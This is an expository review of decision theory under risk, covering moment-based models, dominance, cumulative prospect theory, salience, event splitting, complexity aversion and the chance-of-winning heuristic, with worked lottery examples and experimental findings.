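The raw third moment works better for long shots because it grows with the cube of the prize. A weight of 0.00003 raises the free ticket's value to 1.3 and keeps the value of a 10% chance above zero whatever the prize. But a 90% chance of 500 has a negative third moment, so the new term lowers its value from 225 to −45. The model now ranks getting nothing above a free ticket with those odds, which it ranked correctly without the term.

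Some functions of three moments respect dominance everywhere. Expected utility with a cubic utility function depends only on the mean, the variance and the third moment, and a cubic can keep rising over all amounts of money. But the weight on variance then has to change with the mean. The utility function also curves upwards beyond some amount, so the person likes risk when the sums are large. Adding fixed weights on more moments doesn't remove the difficulty with dominance. Johnstone and Lindley cite a proof by Liu that no set of conditions on a fixed number of moments can guarantee that one lottery dominates another.

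### Higher variance and greater risk

Even outside the extreme cases, a risk-averse person choosing between two lotteries with the same mean need not prefer the one with the lower variance, because a higher variance doesn't guarantee the mean-preserving spread that Rothschild and Stiglitz's theorem requires.

A spread can also be described as added noise. Someone holding N can turn it into L by taking a fair side bet after the draw. If N pays 85, they take a 5% chance of winning 95 and a 95% chance of losing 5. If N pays 135, they take a 55% chance of winning 45 and a 45% chance of losing 55. Each side bet has a mean of zero, so it only adds risk, and the person ends up with 80 or 180 at L's odds.

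Princeton University's *Stochastic Dominance* (2007), a set of lecture notes, gives an example where the variance rises without a mean-preserving spread. The first lottery pays 0, 2, 4 or 6 with equal chances, and the second pays 0.1, 3 or 5.9 with equal chances. Both have a mean of 3, but the variance is 5.0 for the first and 5.6 for the second. If each unit of money is worth twice as much to a person below 3 as above it, their utility function is concave, so they are risk-averse. They still get a higher expected utility from the second lottery, 5.03 compared with 5.00. They prefer it because its average distance from the mean is smaller, at 1.93 compared with 2.00. A mean-preserving spread never reduces the variance, the average distance from the mean or any other such measure of dispersion, but a rise in variance doesn't guarantee that the other measures rise too.

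Variance ranks risk correctly in some families of distributions, including every location-scale family. *A lattice approach to the Beta distribution induced by stochastic dominance* (Braouezec and Cagnol, 2021) proves the same for Beta distributions, which are defined on a fixed interval and can be single-peaked, U-shaped or lopsided. If two Beta distributions have the same mean, the one with the higher variance is a mean-preserving spread of the other, so every risk-averse expected-utility maximiser prefers the one with the lower variance, whatever their skewness and kurtosis. This holds because their cumulative distributions cross only once. The cumulative distributions of listed lotteries often cross several times, as those of the two in the Princeton notes do.

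### Worse on all three moments

In *Risk, Return, Skewness and Preference*, Brockett and Kahane extended the objection to all three moments. They proved that a risk-averse investor may prefer a lottery with a lower mean, higher variance and lower skewness than the alternative, as lotteries A and B illustrate. The proof covers every utility function whose derivatives alternate in sign, including the square root, the logarithm and the usual exponential function.

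| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 0 (0.2), 60 (0.7), 140 (0.1) | 25 (0.6), 100 (0.4) |
| Mean | 56 | 55 |
| Variance | 1,344 | 1,350 |
| Third central moment | 24,192 | 20,250 |
| Skewness | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Equally good sure amount (square-root utility) | 43.6 | 49.0 |

The linear moment model predicts that anyone who likes a high mean, dislikes variance and likes skewness will pick A, whatever the size of the weights. The Taylor expansion of square-root utility has all three tendencies, yet a person with that utility values B 5.4 higher, because A has a one-in-five chance of paying nothing. A defender of the model could add a term for kurtosis, which is much higher for A (3.8 against 1.2), but Brockett and Kahane state that their results carry over to higher moments. G and H have the same four moments, yet they are worth 45.5 and 47.1 to a person with square-root utility.

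Brockett and Garven (1998), in *A Reexamination of the Relationship Between Preferences and Moment Orderings*, constructed similar examples from smooth, single-peaked distributions with equal means, so the effect doesn't depend on a few isolated payoffs. In an earlier version under the same title (1994), they also rejected the defence that returns are approximately normal. Brockett and Kahane had found that a risk-averse person can prefer the higher-variance distribution even when both are arbitrarily close to normal in shape.

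These proofs establish that such pairs exist, but not how often an investor would meet one. Markowitz's correlations of 0.997 and above are evidence that such pairs rarely matter among diversified funds. They matter more in experiments, where the researcher chooses the lotteries and can include a one-in-five chance of winning nothing.

### What "all else equal" can mean

Brockett and Garven (1994) object to economists' common claim that people prefer more skewness, all else equal. They argue that two lotteries usually can't differ in skewness if all their other moments are equal. If two lotteries have the same mean and agree on enough of their higher central moments, they are the same lottery.

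The argument applies to bounded distributions, which have a lowest and a highest possible outcome. In *Moment characterization of higher-order risk preferences*, Ebert (2010) notes that the full sequence of moments determines any such distribution, and that the restriction is harmless in economics because there isn't an infinite amount of money. For bounded lotteries, changing the third central moment always changes other moments too. Ebert proves that the third and all later odd moments of a two-outcome lottery have the same sign. The third moments of L and M have opposite signs, so their fifth, seventh and all later odd moments do too. G and H first differ at the fifth moment.

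The mean can change alone, since adding 10 to every payoff of L leaves all its central moments unchanged. Variance can also change alone, as it does between N and L, if the researcher uses standardised moments. Skewness and kurtosis can't change alone in a bounded lottery. They can in some unbounded distributions with heavy tails, such as the lognormal, a common model of share prices, because different distributions can share all the same moments. An experimenter who lists the payoffs can hold only a few chosen moments equal, so a pair of gambles matched to test skewness or kurtosis always differs in some other moment too.

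Definitions based on shape are stricter than those based on a single moment. Ebert counts one lottery as more skewed than another only if every one of its odd moments is at least as high. *Do investors dislike kurtosis?* takes a similar approach to symmetric distributions with the same mean and variance. The one with higher kurtosis must have more probability near the centre and in the far tails, and less in between. For such pairs, everyone whose utility function has a negative fourth derivative prefers the lower kurtosis. But these stricter definitions leave many pairs, including G and H, unranked.

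### Repairs that respect dominance

Chiu found in 2010 that an expected-utility maximizer's choice between two lotteries depends only on their first three moments if the lotteries are comparable. Two lotteries are comparable if, once both are rescaled to a mean of zero and a variance of one, they are identical or one can be turned into the other by moving spread from the upper part of the distribution to the lower part while keeping the mean and variance fixed. Among comparable lotteries, a person whose utility function has a positive first derivative, a negative second and a positive third likes a higher mean, a lower variance and a higher skewness. This result does not require an approximation.

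Ebert cites Chiu's proof that all two-outcome lotteries are comparable, which is useful because many experiments use them. With more than two outcomes, the condition soon fails. If A and B were comparable, the person with square-root utility would pick A, and they don't. Braouezec and Cagnol remark that two-outcome lotteries are virtually the only setting in which three moments completely determine a distribution. Even when the condition holds, it doesn't justify fixed weights, because the linear model gets the free ticket wrong although the ticket has only two outcomes.

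*Modifying the Mean-Variance Approach to Avoid Violations of Stochastic Dominance* (Blavatskyy, 2010) changes the measure of spread. It values a lottery at $U - \rho\,r$, where $U$ is the expected utility, $r$ is the average shortfall of utility below $U$ (counting outcomes above $U$ as zero), and $\rho$ is a personal constant between −1 and 1. Suppose utility equals money. The free ticket has an expected value of 20 and falls 20 short with probability 0.9, so $r = 18$. Even at $\rho = 1$, the strongest dislike of spread the model allows, the ticket is worth 2.

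The model works because improving an outcome can never raise $r$ by more than it raises $U$, whereas variance has no such limit. The model can also accommodate the Allais paradox, a pattern in which people value certainty more than expected utility allows. But if utility equals money, the model gives L and M the same value, because both have a shortfall of 9. Any preference between them must then come from the curvature of the utility function, which the researcher must estimate before calculating the spread.

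### How much this rules out

The conflicts with expected utility and with dominance matter differently for a model of what people do. If a moment model ranks A above B when a person with square-root utility would prefer B, it has failed as a shortcut for expected utility. But people may not maximise expected utility, and many might choose A. We can't tell from Brockett and Kahane's theorem whether they do.

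Dominance is harder to dismiss, because almost everyone accepts it. Johnstone and Lindley quote a referee who called it "normatively desirable and descriptively accurate". Blavatskyy modified the mean–variance model because it implies violations of dominance that are uncommon in the data. So when a choice resembles the free ticket, a linear moment model is wrong about how real people choose, as well as how ideal ones would.

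People could still choose by moments when the stakes vary less. The 0.01 model never ranks a dominated lottery above the one that dominates it if no outcome is more than 50 above its lottery's mean. The model could therefore fit well in an experiment limited to such lotteries, and the problem would never appear. People might also reject obviously dominated options and compare means and variances only among the rest, as Levy and Sarnat recommended. A researcher could test this psychological hypothesis by looking for the circular choices it predicts between a 10% chance of 200, a 10% chance of 50 and a sure 1.

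## The view that people weight probabilities and outcomes unevenly

Many models of risky choice value a gamble directly from its outcomes and probabilities, without summarising it first. They multiply each outcome's subjective value by a subjective weight for its probability, then add up the products. Someone who treats a 10% chance as if it were nearly 20% will like L, whose rare outcome is a prize, and dislike M, whose rare outcome is nothing. This person appears to seek skewness, although the model has no term for it.

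*Behavioral Models of Decision Making Under Risk* (Birnbaum, 2018) reports that Edwards used a model in which people weight probabilities and outcomes unevenly in 1954, and that Kahneman and Tversky published a variant, prospect theory, in 1979. Economists now mostly use the 1992 revision, cumulative prospect theory.

### How cumulative prospect theory values a lottery

The theory measures each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, often what the person already has. With the estimates that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, the value function is

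$$v(x) = x^{0.88} \ \text{ for gains}, \qquad v(x) = -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} \ \text{ for losses}.$$

The exponent makes each additional euro count for slightly less than the one before, and the factor of 2.25 makes losing 100 count for more than twice as much as winning 100. A weighting function then distorts the probabilities. For gains it is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{0.61}}{\left(p^{0.61} + (1-p)^{0.61}\right)^{1/0.61}},$$

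which turns a probability of 0.01 into 0.06, 0.1 into 0.19, 0.5 into 0.42 and 0.9 into 0.71.

The theory calculates each outcome's decision weight by applying $w$ to the chance of doing at least as well as that outcome and subtracting $w$ of the chance of doing strictly better, rather than by applying $w$ to the outcome's own probability. In gamble H, which pays 100, 60 or 20 with probabilities 1/16, 10/16 and 5/16, the decision weight on 100 is $w(1/16) = 0.15$. The weight on 60 is $w(11/16) - w(1/16) = 0.38$, and 20 gets the remaining 0.47. The weights add up to one, but the best and worst payoffs get more weight than their probabilities and the middle one gets less.

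L and M pay only gains, so loss aversion plays no part in their values.

| | L | M |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the better payoff | 0.19 on 180 | 0.71 on 100 |
| Weight on the worse payoff | 0.81 on 80 | 0.29 on 0 |
| Value in cumulative prospect theory | 56.5 | 41.0 |
| Equally good sure amount | 98 | 68 |
| Expected utility with the same value function | 52.2 | 51.8 |
| Equally good sure amount | 89.5 | 88.7 |

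With undistorted probabilities, the same value function rates the two gambles almost equally, so nearly all of the gap of 15 comes from the weights. The person would also choose L over a sure 90, its mean, which nobody with a concave utility function would do. Although G and H share all four moments, cumulative prospect theory values G at a sure 42 and H at a sure 46. It also correctly gives the free ticket a positive value. A 10% chance of 200 is worth about 30 to this person, whereas the 0.01 model valued it at −16.

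Ranking the outcomes keeps the theory from violating dominance. Birnbaum compares a coin flip between 102 and 101 with a gamble that pays 99 or 100 with probability 0.01 each and 98 otherwise. If $w$ applies to each probability separately, the weights add up to only 0.84 for the coin flip but 0.98 for the other gamble, so the gamble that is worse in every outcome gets the higher value. In an extreme case from Wakker's (2023) *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, a lottery with 99 slightly different payoffs just above 1, and a 1% chance of nothing, is valued the same as a sure 6.9. Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 version relied instead on people noticing and discarding dominated options before valuing the rest.

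Cumulative weighting still makes some odd predictions. With the 1992 parameters, a one-in-a-million chance of winning a million is worth as much as a sure 69, although its mean is 1, and this value keeps growing as the prize rises and the odds lengthen in proportion. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster cite proofs that a firm could earn unlimited profits by selling sufficiently skewed lotteries to customers who weight probabilities this way.

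### Salience and relative skewness

Moment models, expected utility and cumulative prospect theory all give a lottery a score that doesn't depend on the alternative. Salience theory, which dates from 2012, assumes instead that people compare two options state by state, where a state is a pair of payoffs that can occur together. States in which the payoffs differ a lot attract attention. For a given difference, a state attracts less attention when both payoffs are larger, so 0 against 10 stands out more than 100 against 110. If $\sigma(x_s, y_s)$ is the salience of state $s$ and $p_s$ its probability, the value of lottery $X$ next to lottery $Y$ is

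$$U(X \mid Y) = \frac{\sum_s p_s\,\sigma(x_s,y_s)\,x_s}{\sum_s p_s\,\sigma(x_s,y_s)} .$$

Suppose one spin of a wheel with ten equal fields decides both L and M. On nine fields, L pays 80 and M pays 100. On the tenth, L pays 180 and M pays nothing. As a simple illustration, let the salience of each state be the difference between the two payoffs divided by their sum, which is 1/9 for the common state and 1 for the rare one. Multiplying by the probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, gives 0.1 for both states, so the person weights them equally and values L at 130 and M at 50.

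The value can change if the wheel links the payoffs differently, even though each lottery keeps its own outcomes and probabilities. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster capture this with relative skewness. One lottery is skewed relative to another if the difference between their payoffs has positive skewness. In one of their pairs, the left-skewed lottery pays 135 with probability 0.64 and otherwise 60, and the right-skewed one pays 81 with probability 0.64 and otherwise 156. If the wheel sets each lottery's good outcome against the other's bad one, the right-skewed lottery either loses by 54 or wins by 96, so the striking contrast favours it. If the payoffs rise and fall together as far as possible, the right-skewed lottery wins by 21 in 72% of cases and loses by 54 in the other 28%, so the striking contrast favours the left-skewed lottery.

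Their first experiment tested plain skewness. Each of 62 people made 12 choices between a two-outcome lottery and a sure sum equal to its mean. The variance was always 225, the mean was 30 or 50, and the skewness ranged from −1.5 to 6.9. Each extra unit of skewness raised the share taking the lottery by about 10 percentage points. A large majority preferred a lottery paying 80 with a 20% chance and 42.5 otherwise to a sure 50. A concave utility function can't produce that majority, even with noisy choices, because noise can push the share towards 50% but not beyond it.

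A moment model with a positive weight on skewness can produce it. But raising the mean from 30 to 50 also increased the share taking the lottery by 14.5 points. The linear moment model predicts no change, because the higher mean adds 20 to the value of both options. Skewness also seems to matter outside the laboratory. *Skewness Preferences* (Dertwinkel-Kalt, Kasinger and Schneider, 2022) found that, in 4.45 million online poker decisions, players insured 20.0% of left-skewed risks and 14.2% of right-skewed ones.

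The second experiment showed participants six matched pairs of lotteries, each once with the payoffs opposed and once with them aligned. Three pairs had skewness of ±2.7 and three had ±0.6. The experiment had 79 participants, and a preregistered replication had 113. For the less skewed pairs, the share choosing the right-skewed lottery was about 13 percentage points lower when the payoffs were aligned than when they were opposed. For the strongly skewed pairs, which include L and M scaled up by 1.2, more than 90% chose the right-skewed lottery in both arrangements.

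No model that scores each lottery separately can predict the 13-point shift. Each lottery has the same outcomes and probabilities in both arrangements, so its moments, expected utility and prospect-theory value stay the same. The logit rule then gives the same choice probability for both arrangements.

However, changing the link between the payoffs also changed the display. Opposed payoffs fit in two columns, but aligned payoffs needed three, so some payoffs appeared twice. *Salience or event-splitting* (Loewenfeld and Zheng, 2024) separated the two changes in an experiment with 296 students in Beijing. Half saw layouts like the original ones, and the other half always saw three columns. With the number of columns fixed, 51% chose the right-skewed lottery in the more symmetric pairs when the payoffs were opposed and 53% when they were aligned, a difference well within chance. With the original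 layouts, the shares were 42% and 56%, the opposite shift to the one Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster found.

A later article, *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk* (2026), finds that the correlation between payoffs affects choices overall, but in the opposite direction to the one salience theory predicts. The effect comes from a minority of participants. So the evidence that relative skewness drives choices is weak. The evidence that the layout matters is stronger, and it counts against more models.

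### One lottery written in two ways

In Loewenfeld and Zheng's experiment, 42% of students chose the right-skewed lottery when they saw the lotteries in two columns. Other students saw the same lotteries, linked in the same way, in three columns, and 51% of them chose it. The three-column version divides one column into two with the same outcomes, which psychologists call event splitting. For example, M's 0.9 chance of 100 could be described as two separate 0.45 chances of 100. The distribution and its moments would not change, and expected utility and cumulative prospect theory would give M the same value in both forms.

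Birnbaum developed models in which the way a gamble is described affects its value. In his transfer of attention exchange model, each line of the description gets attention according to its probability, and some of that attention then moves from better payoffs to worse ones. With his usual parameters, a line with probability $p$ starts with attention $p^{0.7}$, and in a two-line gamble a third of the better payoff's attention moves to the worse one. A gamble's value is its average payoff weighted by attention. This gives 92 for L and 55 for M, so the model also predicts a preference for L. Two lines of probability 0.45 get more attention in total than a single line of 0.9, so splitting M's good outcome this way raises M's value from 55 to 64.

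Birnbaum and Navarrete used this in 1998 to design a choice between two gambles, one of which dominates the other:

| | Dominant gamble | Dominated gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 96 (0.90), 14 (0.05), 12 (0.05) | 96 (0.85), 90 (0.05), 12 (0.10) |
| Mean | 87.7 | 87.3 |
| Variance | 620 | 632 |
| Value in Birnbaum's model | 45.8 | 63.1 |

About 70% of undergraduates chose the dominated gamble. The mistake is easy to see when both gambles are split into outcomes with probabilities 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. The better gamble then pays 96, 96, 14 and 12, while the dominated one pays 96, 90, 12 and 12. Birnbaum reports dozens of later studies that found similar results with different incentives and different ways of presenting the gambles.

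Cumulative prospect theory can't produce this majority with any parameters, because it always respects dominance. A linear moment model can violate dominance, but it doesn't predict this violation. The dominant gamble has a higher mean and a lower variance, and the two gambles' skewness differs by less than 0.02, so someone who dislikes variance should lean towards the dominant gamble unless they put an enormous weight on skewness. Blavatskyy regarded violations of dominance as uncommon, but how common they are seems to depend on how easily people can see the dominance.

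Event splitting also affects the Allais paradox, which did much to discredit expected utility. Many people prefer a sure million to a gamble with a 10% chance of two million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 10% chance of two million to an 11% chance of one million. Under expected utility, with amounts in millions, both choices depend on whether $0.11\,u(1)$ exceeds $0.10\,u(2) + 0.01\,u(0)$, so the two preferences contradict each other. Cumulative prospect theory allows the pattern because it gives a large weight to the 1% chance of nothing.

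Birnbaum tested this account by splitting the outcomes of both gambles into lines with matching probabilities. If uneven weights by rank cause the paradox, it should persist after the split. But people's choices changed, and the changes that remained went in the opposite direction to the one cumulative prospect theory requires. Similarly, Loewenfeld and Zheng found that changing only the link between the payoffs lowered the frequency of the Allais pattern by about 1 point on average, and then changing the layout as well raised it by 34 points.

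Wakker counts nine papers in which splitting an outcome mostly makes a lottery with gains more attractive, three in which it mostly makes the lottery less attractive, and five with no clear direction. Birnbaum's model predicts some of this variation, since splitting the best outcome raises a gamble's value and splitting the worst outcome lowers it. But the three-column layout in Beijing repeated the left-skewed lottery's better payoff and the right-skewed lottery's worse one. According to the model, this should have made the right-skewed lottery less popular, but it became more popular.

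### Testing whether rank matters

Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, measured the weights directly. They started with a lottery that paid 24 with probability 0.3, 18 with probability 0.3 and some amount $X$ with probability 0.4. They then raised the 24 to 29 and found how far they could lower the 18 before people stopped preferring the new lottery. The largest cut people accepted shows how much weight they gave the 24 compared with the 18.

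In cumulative prospect theory, the size of this cut depends on where $X$ ranks among the payoffs. If $X$ is the best payoff, the weight on 24 is $w(0.7) - w(0.4) = 0.16$. If $X$ lies between 18 and 24, then 24 is the best payoff and its weight is $w(0.3) = 0.32$. The weight on 18 is 0.47 in both cases. If we treat value as proportional to money over these small amounts, the person should accept a cut of about 1.8 in the first case and 3.4 in the second.

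The actual cuts changed by between −3% and +3%, whereas cumulative prospect theory, calibrated in the usual way, predicted that raising $X$ past 24 would reduce the cut by 22% to 46%. The estimates rule out changes in the weights of more than 7%. People could have ignored $X$ because it was common to both options, but a second design without a common payoff gave the same result. Participants still treated probabilities unevenly, since their answers implied a clearly curved weighting function when Bernheim and Sprenger varied the probabilities and kept the ranks fixed.

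Wakker replied that payoffs in the experiment differed by only a few units, which invites what Ramsey in 1931 called "reluctance to bother about trifles". Participants who face hundreds of such choices may consistently follow a rule unrelated to what they want. An earlier experiment by Diecidue, Wakker and Zeelenberg used differences of at least €20 and mostly supported rank dependence, though it found some weights that changed when ranks did not. Wakker also points out that Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022), in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, raised the payoff difference to 20 in only one incentivised choice.

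This objection has some force, because inattention could explain the null result. But inattentive participants would probably not have responded to the probabilities in such an orderly way, so it seems to be up to defenders of rank dependence to repeat the test at higher stakes. Wakker, who defends rank dependence, lists 59 references that report violations of prospect theory, but keeps the theory because he sees no better alternative. He argues that dropping rank dependence brings back absurdities like the lottery worth 6.9.

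The dispute doesn't affect the calculation for L and M, because the 1979 and 1992 versions of prospect theory give identical values for lotteries with two gains. They differ only when a lottery has more than two outcomes.

Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, raised a separate doubt about the reference point. They gave 177 undergraduates and 94 MBA students 100 choices each, some of them framed as losses from money the experimenters had just provided. Most people behaved as if they subtracted the loss from that money and considered what remained. Rank-dependent utility, which keeps the uneven weights but doesn't treat losses separately, described the choices better than cumulative prospect theory.

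### Noise and complexity

Some apparent probability weighting may come from noise. Suppose someone maximises expected utility with noise that follows the logit rule, and chooses a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000 80% of the time. Dividing both probabilities by four gives a choice between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. If winning nothing has zero utility, this also divides the difference in expected utility by four, and the logit rule predicts that the person takes the safer option only 59% of the time. A researcher who expected the same shares in both choices would mistake this noise for a common ratio effect, a standard violation of expected utility.

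McGranaghan and colleagues made this argument in 2024. They asked people to value the gambles instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic common ratio effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, replied that valuations can mislead too, and proposed a stricter test on choices. The usual kinds of noise can move the share of people choosing a gamble towards 50% but not past it, so they counted an effect only when the majority switched sides. Of 143 earlier experiments, 41% showed the common ratio effect by this test and 7% showed its reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' own data, each appeared in 10% of cases. Noise therefore explains part of the older evidence but not all, and the effect depends heavily on which payoffs and probabilities the researcher picks.

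Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, argued that the weighting isn't specific to risk. Participants valued lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and riskless "mirrors" of them, such as a certain payment of 10% of $25, which is $2.50 described in a complicated way. People overvalued the small percentages and undervalued the large ones to a similar degree in both tasks, and those who did so in one tended to do so in the other.

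Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, re-analysed the data and traced the similarity to the 75% of participants who made mistakes on the comprehension questions. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, replied that among the other 25% the pattern disappears at the median but remains at the mean and in tests that compare whole distributions.

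The choice between mean and median matters a lot here. If 80% of people correctly value the mirror at $2.50 and 20% answer at random between $0 and $25, the median stays near $2.50 but the mean is $4.50, as if people gave a 10% chance a weight of 0.18. That is almost exactly Tversky and Kahneman's figure, though nobody in this group distorts a probability. Confusion can therefore produce the same pattern as probability weighting, but this doesn't settle the argument, because Oprea's result doesn't rest on the mean alone. Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, adds that the article never rejected prospect theory as a description of behaviour. Even if the pattern does come from difficulty, cumulative prospect theory could still predict choices like L over M, though the prediction might weaken for people who understand the options well.

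Other researchers propose that people dislike complexity itself. Bernheim and Sprenger found that splitting one payoff into two slightly different ones abruptly lowered the amount people would accept in place of the lottery, and suggested that people prefer lotteries with fewer outcomes. In *Caution in the Face of Complexity* (2025), de Clippel, Moscariello and colleagues found that people undervalue options they find complex in tasks as different as visual perception and updating beliefs.

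*Simplicity and Risk* (Puri, 2025) tested this with lotteries that had 2, 4, 8 or 16 outcomes and were built to have similar moments. In a design that Puri (2022) registered in advance, online participants gave the sure amount they considered as good as each lottery. As the number of outcomes grew, people demanded a larger discount for risk and violated dominance more often. A model that uses only moments predicts the same value for lotteries with the same moments, however many outcomes they have. The nine papers in which splitting made lotteries more attractive mostly repeated the same payoff on two lines, while Puri added different payoffs. These results could both hold if people like seeing a payoff listed twice but dislike having to think about many different amounts.

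L and M both have two outcomes, so a dislike of complexity can't explain a preference for L over M and could at most supplement uneven weighting. *Evaluating and Extending Theories of Choice Under Risk* (Fudenberg and Puri, 2021) combines the two for this reason. Complexity may also change how people choose, as well as how much they like an option. In *Testing Models of Complexity Aversion*, Georgalos and Nabil (2025) re-analysed a lottery experiment and found that, for most participants, a set of simple rules of thumb fitted and predicted choices better than models that calculate an expected value and adjust it for complexity.

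## The view that people look at the chance of winning, targets and worst cases

Someone choosing between L and M may never value either gamble as a whole. They may notice only that M can pay nothing. Someone who owes 100 may notice that M pays at least 100 nine times in ten, and L only once in ten. The worst payoff and the chance of reaching a target are simple facts about a gamble, but variance and skewness combine them with everything else in the distribution.

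### Chances and amounts

In *Relative Importance of Probabilities and Payoffs in Risk Taking* (2006, a reprint of work from 1968), Slovic and Lichtenstein describe a bet with one gain and one loss by four numbers: the chance of winning, the amount to win, the chance of losing and the amount to lose. They argue that people attend most to the numbers they believe matter for the decision. Someone with little money and a great fear of losing it may decide almost entirely by the amount to lose.

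People can also weigh different features of a gamble when they choose than when they set a price. Suppose one bet has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and another has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their means are almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94, but their variances are 0.25 and 72. If people choose mainly by the chances and set prices mainly by the amounts, they will pick the first bet but put a higher price on the second. Many people do this, a pattern psychologists call preference reversal. A model that gives each gamble a single value can't produce both answers, except through random error in the responses.

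Payne and Braunstein (1971), in *Preferences among gambles with equal underlying distributions*, found that people's choices depended on which version of a gamble they saw, even when the versions had identical distributions. For example, suppose that one spinner determines whether a player wins 10 and another independently determines whether the player loses 10. If the chances are 40% for the win and 30% for the loss, the player ends up 10 ahead with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, 10 behind with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and level otherwise. Chances of 70% and 60% give the same three probabilities. Only the displayed numbers differ, so a preference between the two versions counts against the same models as event splitting does, including moment models.

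### Improving one outcome of a gamble

A later experiment used the sign of the outcomes to separate the chance of winning from the moments. The researchers asked 375 people to imagine owning a gamble that pays 100, 50, 0, −25 or −50, each with probability 0.2, and to say which outcome they would rather improve. Adding 25 to any one outcome raises the mean from 15 to 20, but the effect on the gamble's other features depends on which outcome is improved.

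| Outcome improved | Mean | Variance | Chance of a gain | Chance of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 2,900 | 40% | 40% |
| 100 becomes 125 | 20 | 3,850 | 40% | 40% |
| 50 becomes 75 | 20 | 3,350 | 40% | 40% |
| 0 becomes 25 | 20 | 2,850 | 60% | 40% |
| −25 becomes 0 | 20 | 2,600 | 40% | 20% |
| −50 becomes −25 | 20 | 2,350 | 40% | 40% |

Someone who dislikes variance should improve the −50. Of the three changes that reduce the variance, this one also gives the highest skewness, so someone who also likes skewness should make the same choice. So should anyone with a concave utility function, because an extra 25 adds the most utility to the worst outcome. Cumulative prospect theory with the 1992 parameters also favors improving the −50, which adds 8.3 to the gamble's value, compared with 5.1 for the −25 and 1.8 for the 0.

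But people responded most to changes that raised the overall chance of a gain or lowered that of a loss. In a second study, with 151 people, they still responded to the chance of a loss even when reducing it meant accepting a lower mean. The changes in the table that matter to such a person are the ones to the 0 and the −25, the outcomes closest to the line between winning and losing.

Venkatraman, Payne and Huettel (2014), in *An overall probability of winning heuristic for complex risky decisions*, propose that people often choose the gamble with the best overall chance of winning. They tested this in three studies of gambles with several outcomes, some of them gains and some losses. They tracked eye movements as well as choices, which helps because two people can make the same choice after reading different numbers. Someone following the rule needs to know each outcome's probability and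 whether it is a gain or a loss, but not its size. Both kinds of data supported the idea that people often use the rule, though how often varied systematically with the situation and between individuals.

Complexity may explain some of this. Two gambles with five outcomes each involve twenty numbers, and adding up the chances of winning is an easy way to reduce them to two. If people use the rule for that reason, it should matter less in choices like L against M, which involve only a few numbers.

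### Security, potential and aspiration level

Lopes (1986), in *Between Hope and Fear*, also used gambles with many outcomes, arguing that real risks seldom have just two. Each of her lotteries has 100 tickets and a mean of about $100. In the "long shot", 31 tickets win nothing, 22 win $49, and the rest win larger prizes, up to $439 for a single ticket. In the "short shot", one ticket wins nothing, two win $13, and 31 win the top prize of $130.

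Lopes's main objection to moment models is psychological. The models assume that variance and skewness each mean something to the person choosing, but it is hard to judge by eye which of two lotteries has the higher variance when they also differ in skewness. Lopes asked 14 graduate students to write down the reasons for their choices as they made them. They mostly wrote about their chance of winning at least a certain amount. One student who preferred the short shot wanted "greater chances of winning a little something".

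Lopes used the Lorenz curve, which economists use to describe inequality of wealth, to show what such people attend to. She ordered the tickets from worst to best and plotted the share of the total prize money paid by the worst 10%, 20% and so on. In the long shot, the worst 31 tickets pay nothing. The worst 53 pay 22 × $49 = $1,078 out of about $10,000, or 11%. If every ticket paid $100, they would pay 53%.

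In her theory, people who seek security look mostly at the worst tickets on this curve, and people who seek potential look mostly at the best. Lopes treats this difference as a lasting disposition, but the aspiration level depends on the situation. It is the amount a person needs or thinks it reasonable to hope for, and a lottery is more attractive the more likely it is to deliver that amount. Lopes multiplies the two parts together, so a lottery that does badly on either gets a low score.

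When a security-minded person chooses among gains, the aims of avoiding the worst outcomes and reaching a target usually favor the same gamble. The short shot's lowest prizes are better than the long shot's, and it has a better chance of paying at least $50. When the same prizes become losses, the two aims conflict. Someone who hopes to lose no more than $50 has a 53% chance of doing so with the long shot and a much smaller chance with the short shot, but the long shot can lose $439 and the short shot at most $130.

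Schneider and Lopes looked for signs of this conflict in two groups of 30 students. One group had taken the sure sum in all five screening questions, and the other had gambled in at least four. Everyone then chose one option from each possible pair of ten options. Among gains, the cautious group's preferences fell steadily from a sure $100 to the long shots. Among losses, they liked the options at both extremes least and those in the middle best. The other group showed roughly the reverse, with a steady order for losses and a complicated one for gains.

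If the cautious group had a fixed dislike of variance, their preferences would follow a steady order for losses as well as gains. Coombs and Pruitt's idea that people have an ideal level of variance could explain why preferences for losses peak in the middle, but the same people would then need a different ideal for gains. Lopes's theory accounts for both patterns with one disposition. Its weak point is that she didn't measure people's aspiration levels. She assumed $50 for cautious people and, for the others, $80 for gains and $20 for losses, because these amounts seemed plausible.

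The target can also change with the options on offer. One student preferred the short shot to the long shot among losses, because the most they could lose with it was $130. The same student then took the long shot to avoid a sure loss of $100. This behaviour is believable, but a theory that lets the target change this easily is hard to refute unless the researcher fixes the target in advance.

### The chance of a loss and the sense of risk

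People can call a gamble risky and still choose it, so researchers have studied judgments of risk separately from choices. In Payne (1975), *Relation of perceived risk to preferences among gambles*, 47 undergraduates compared pairs of three-outcome gambles with approximately equal means and variances. Their judgments of which gamble was riskier depended most on the chance of losing. Their choices were more closely related to the amounts when winning was likelier than losing in both gambles, and to the probabilities when losing was likelier.

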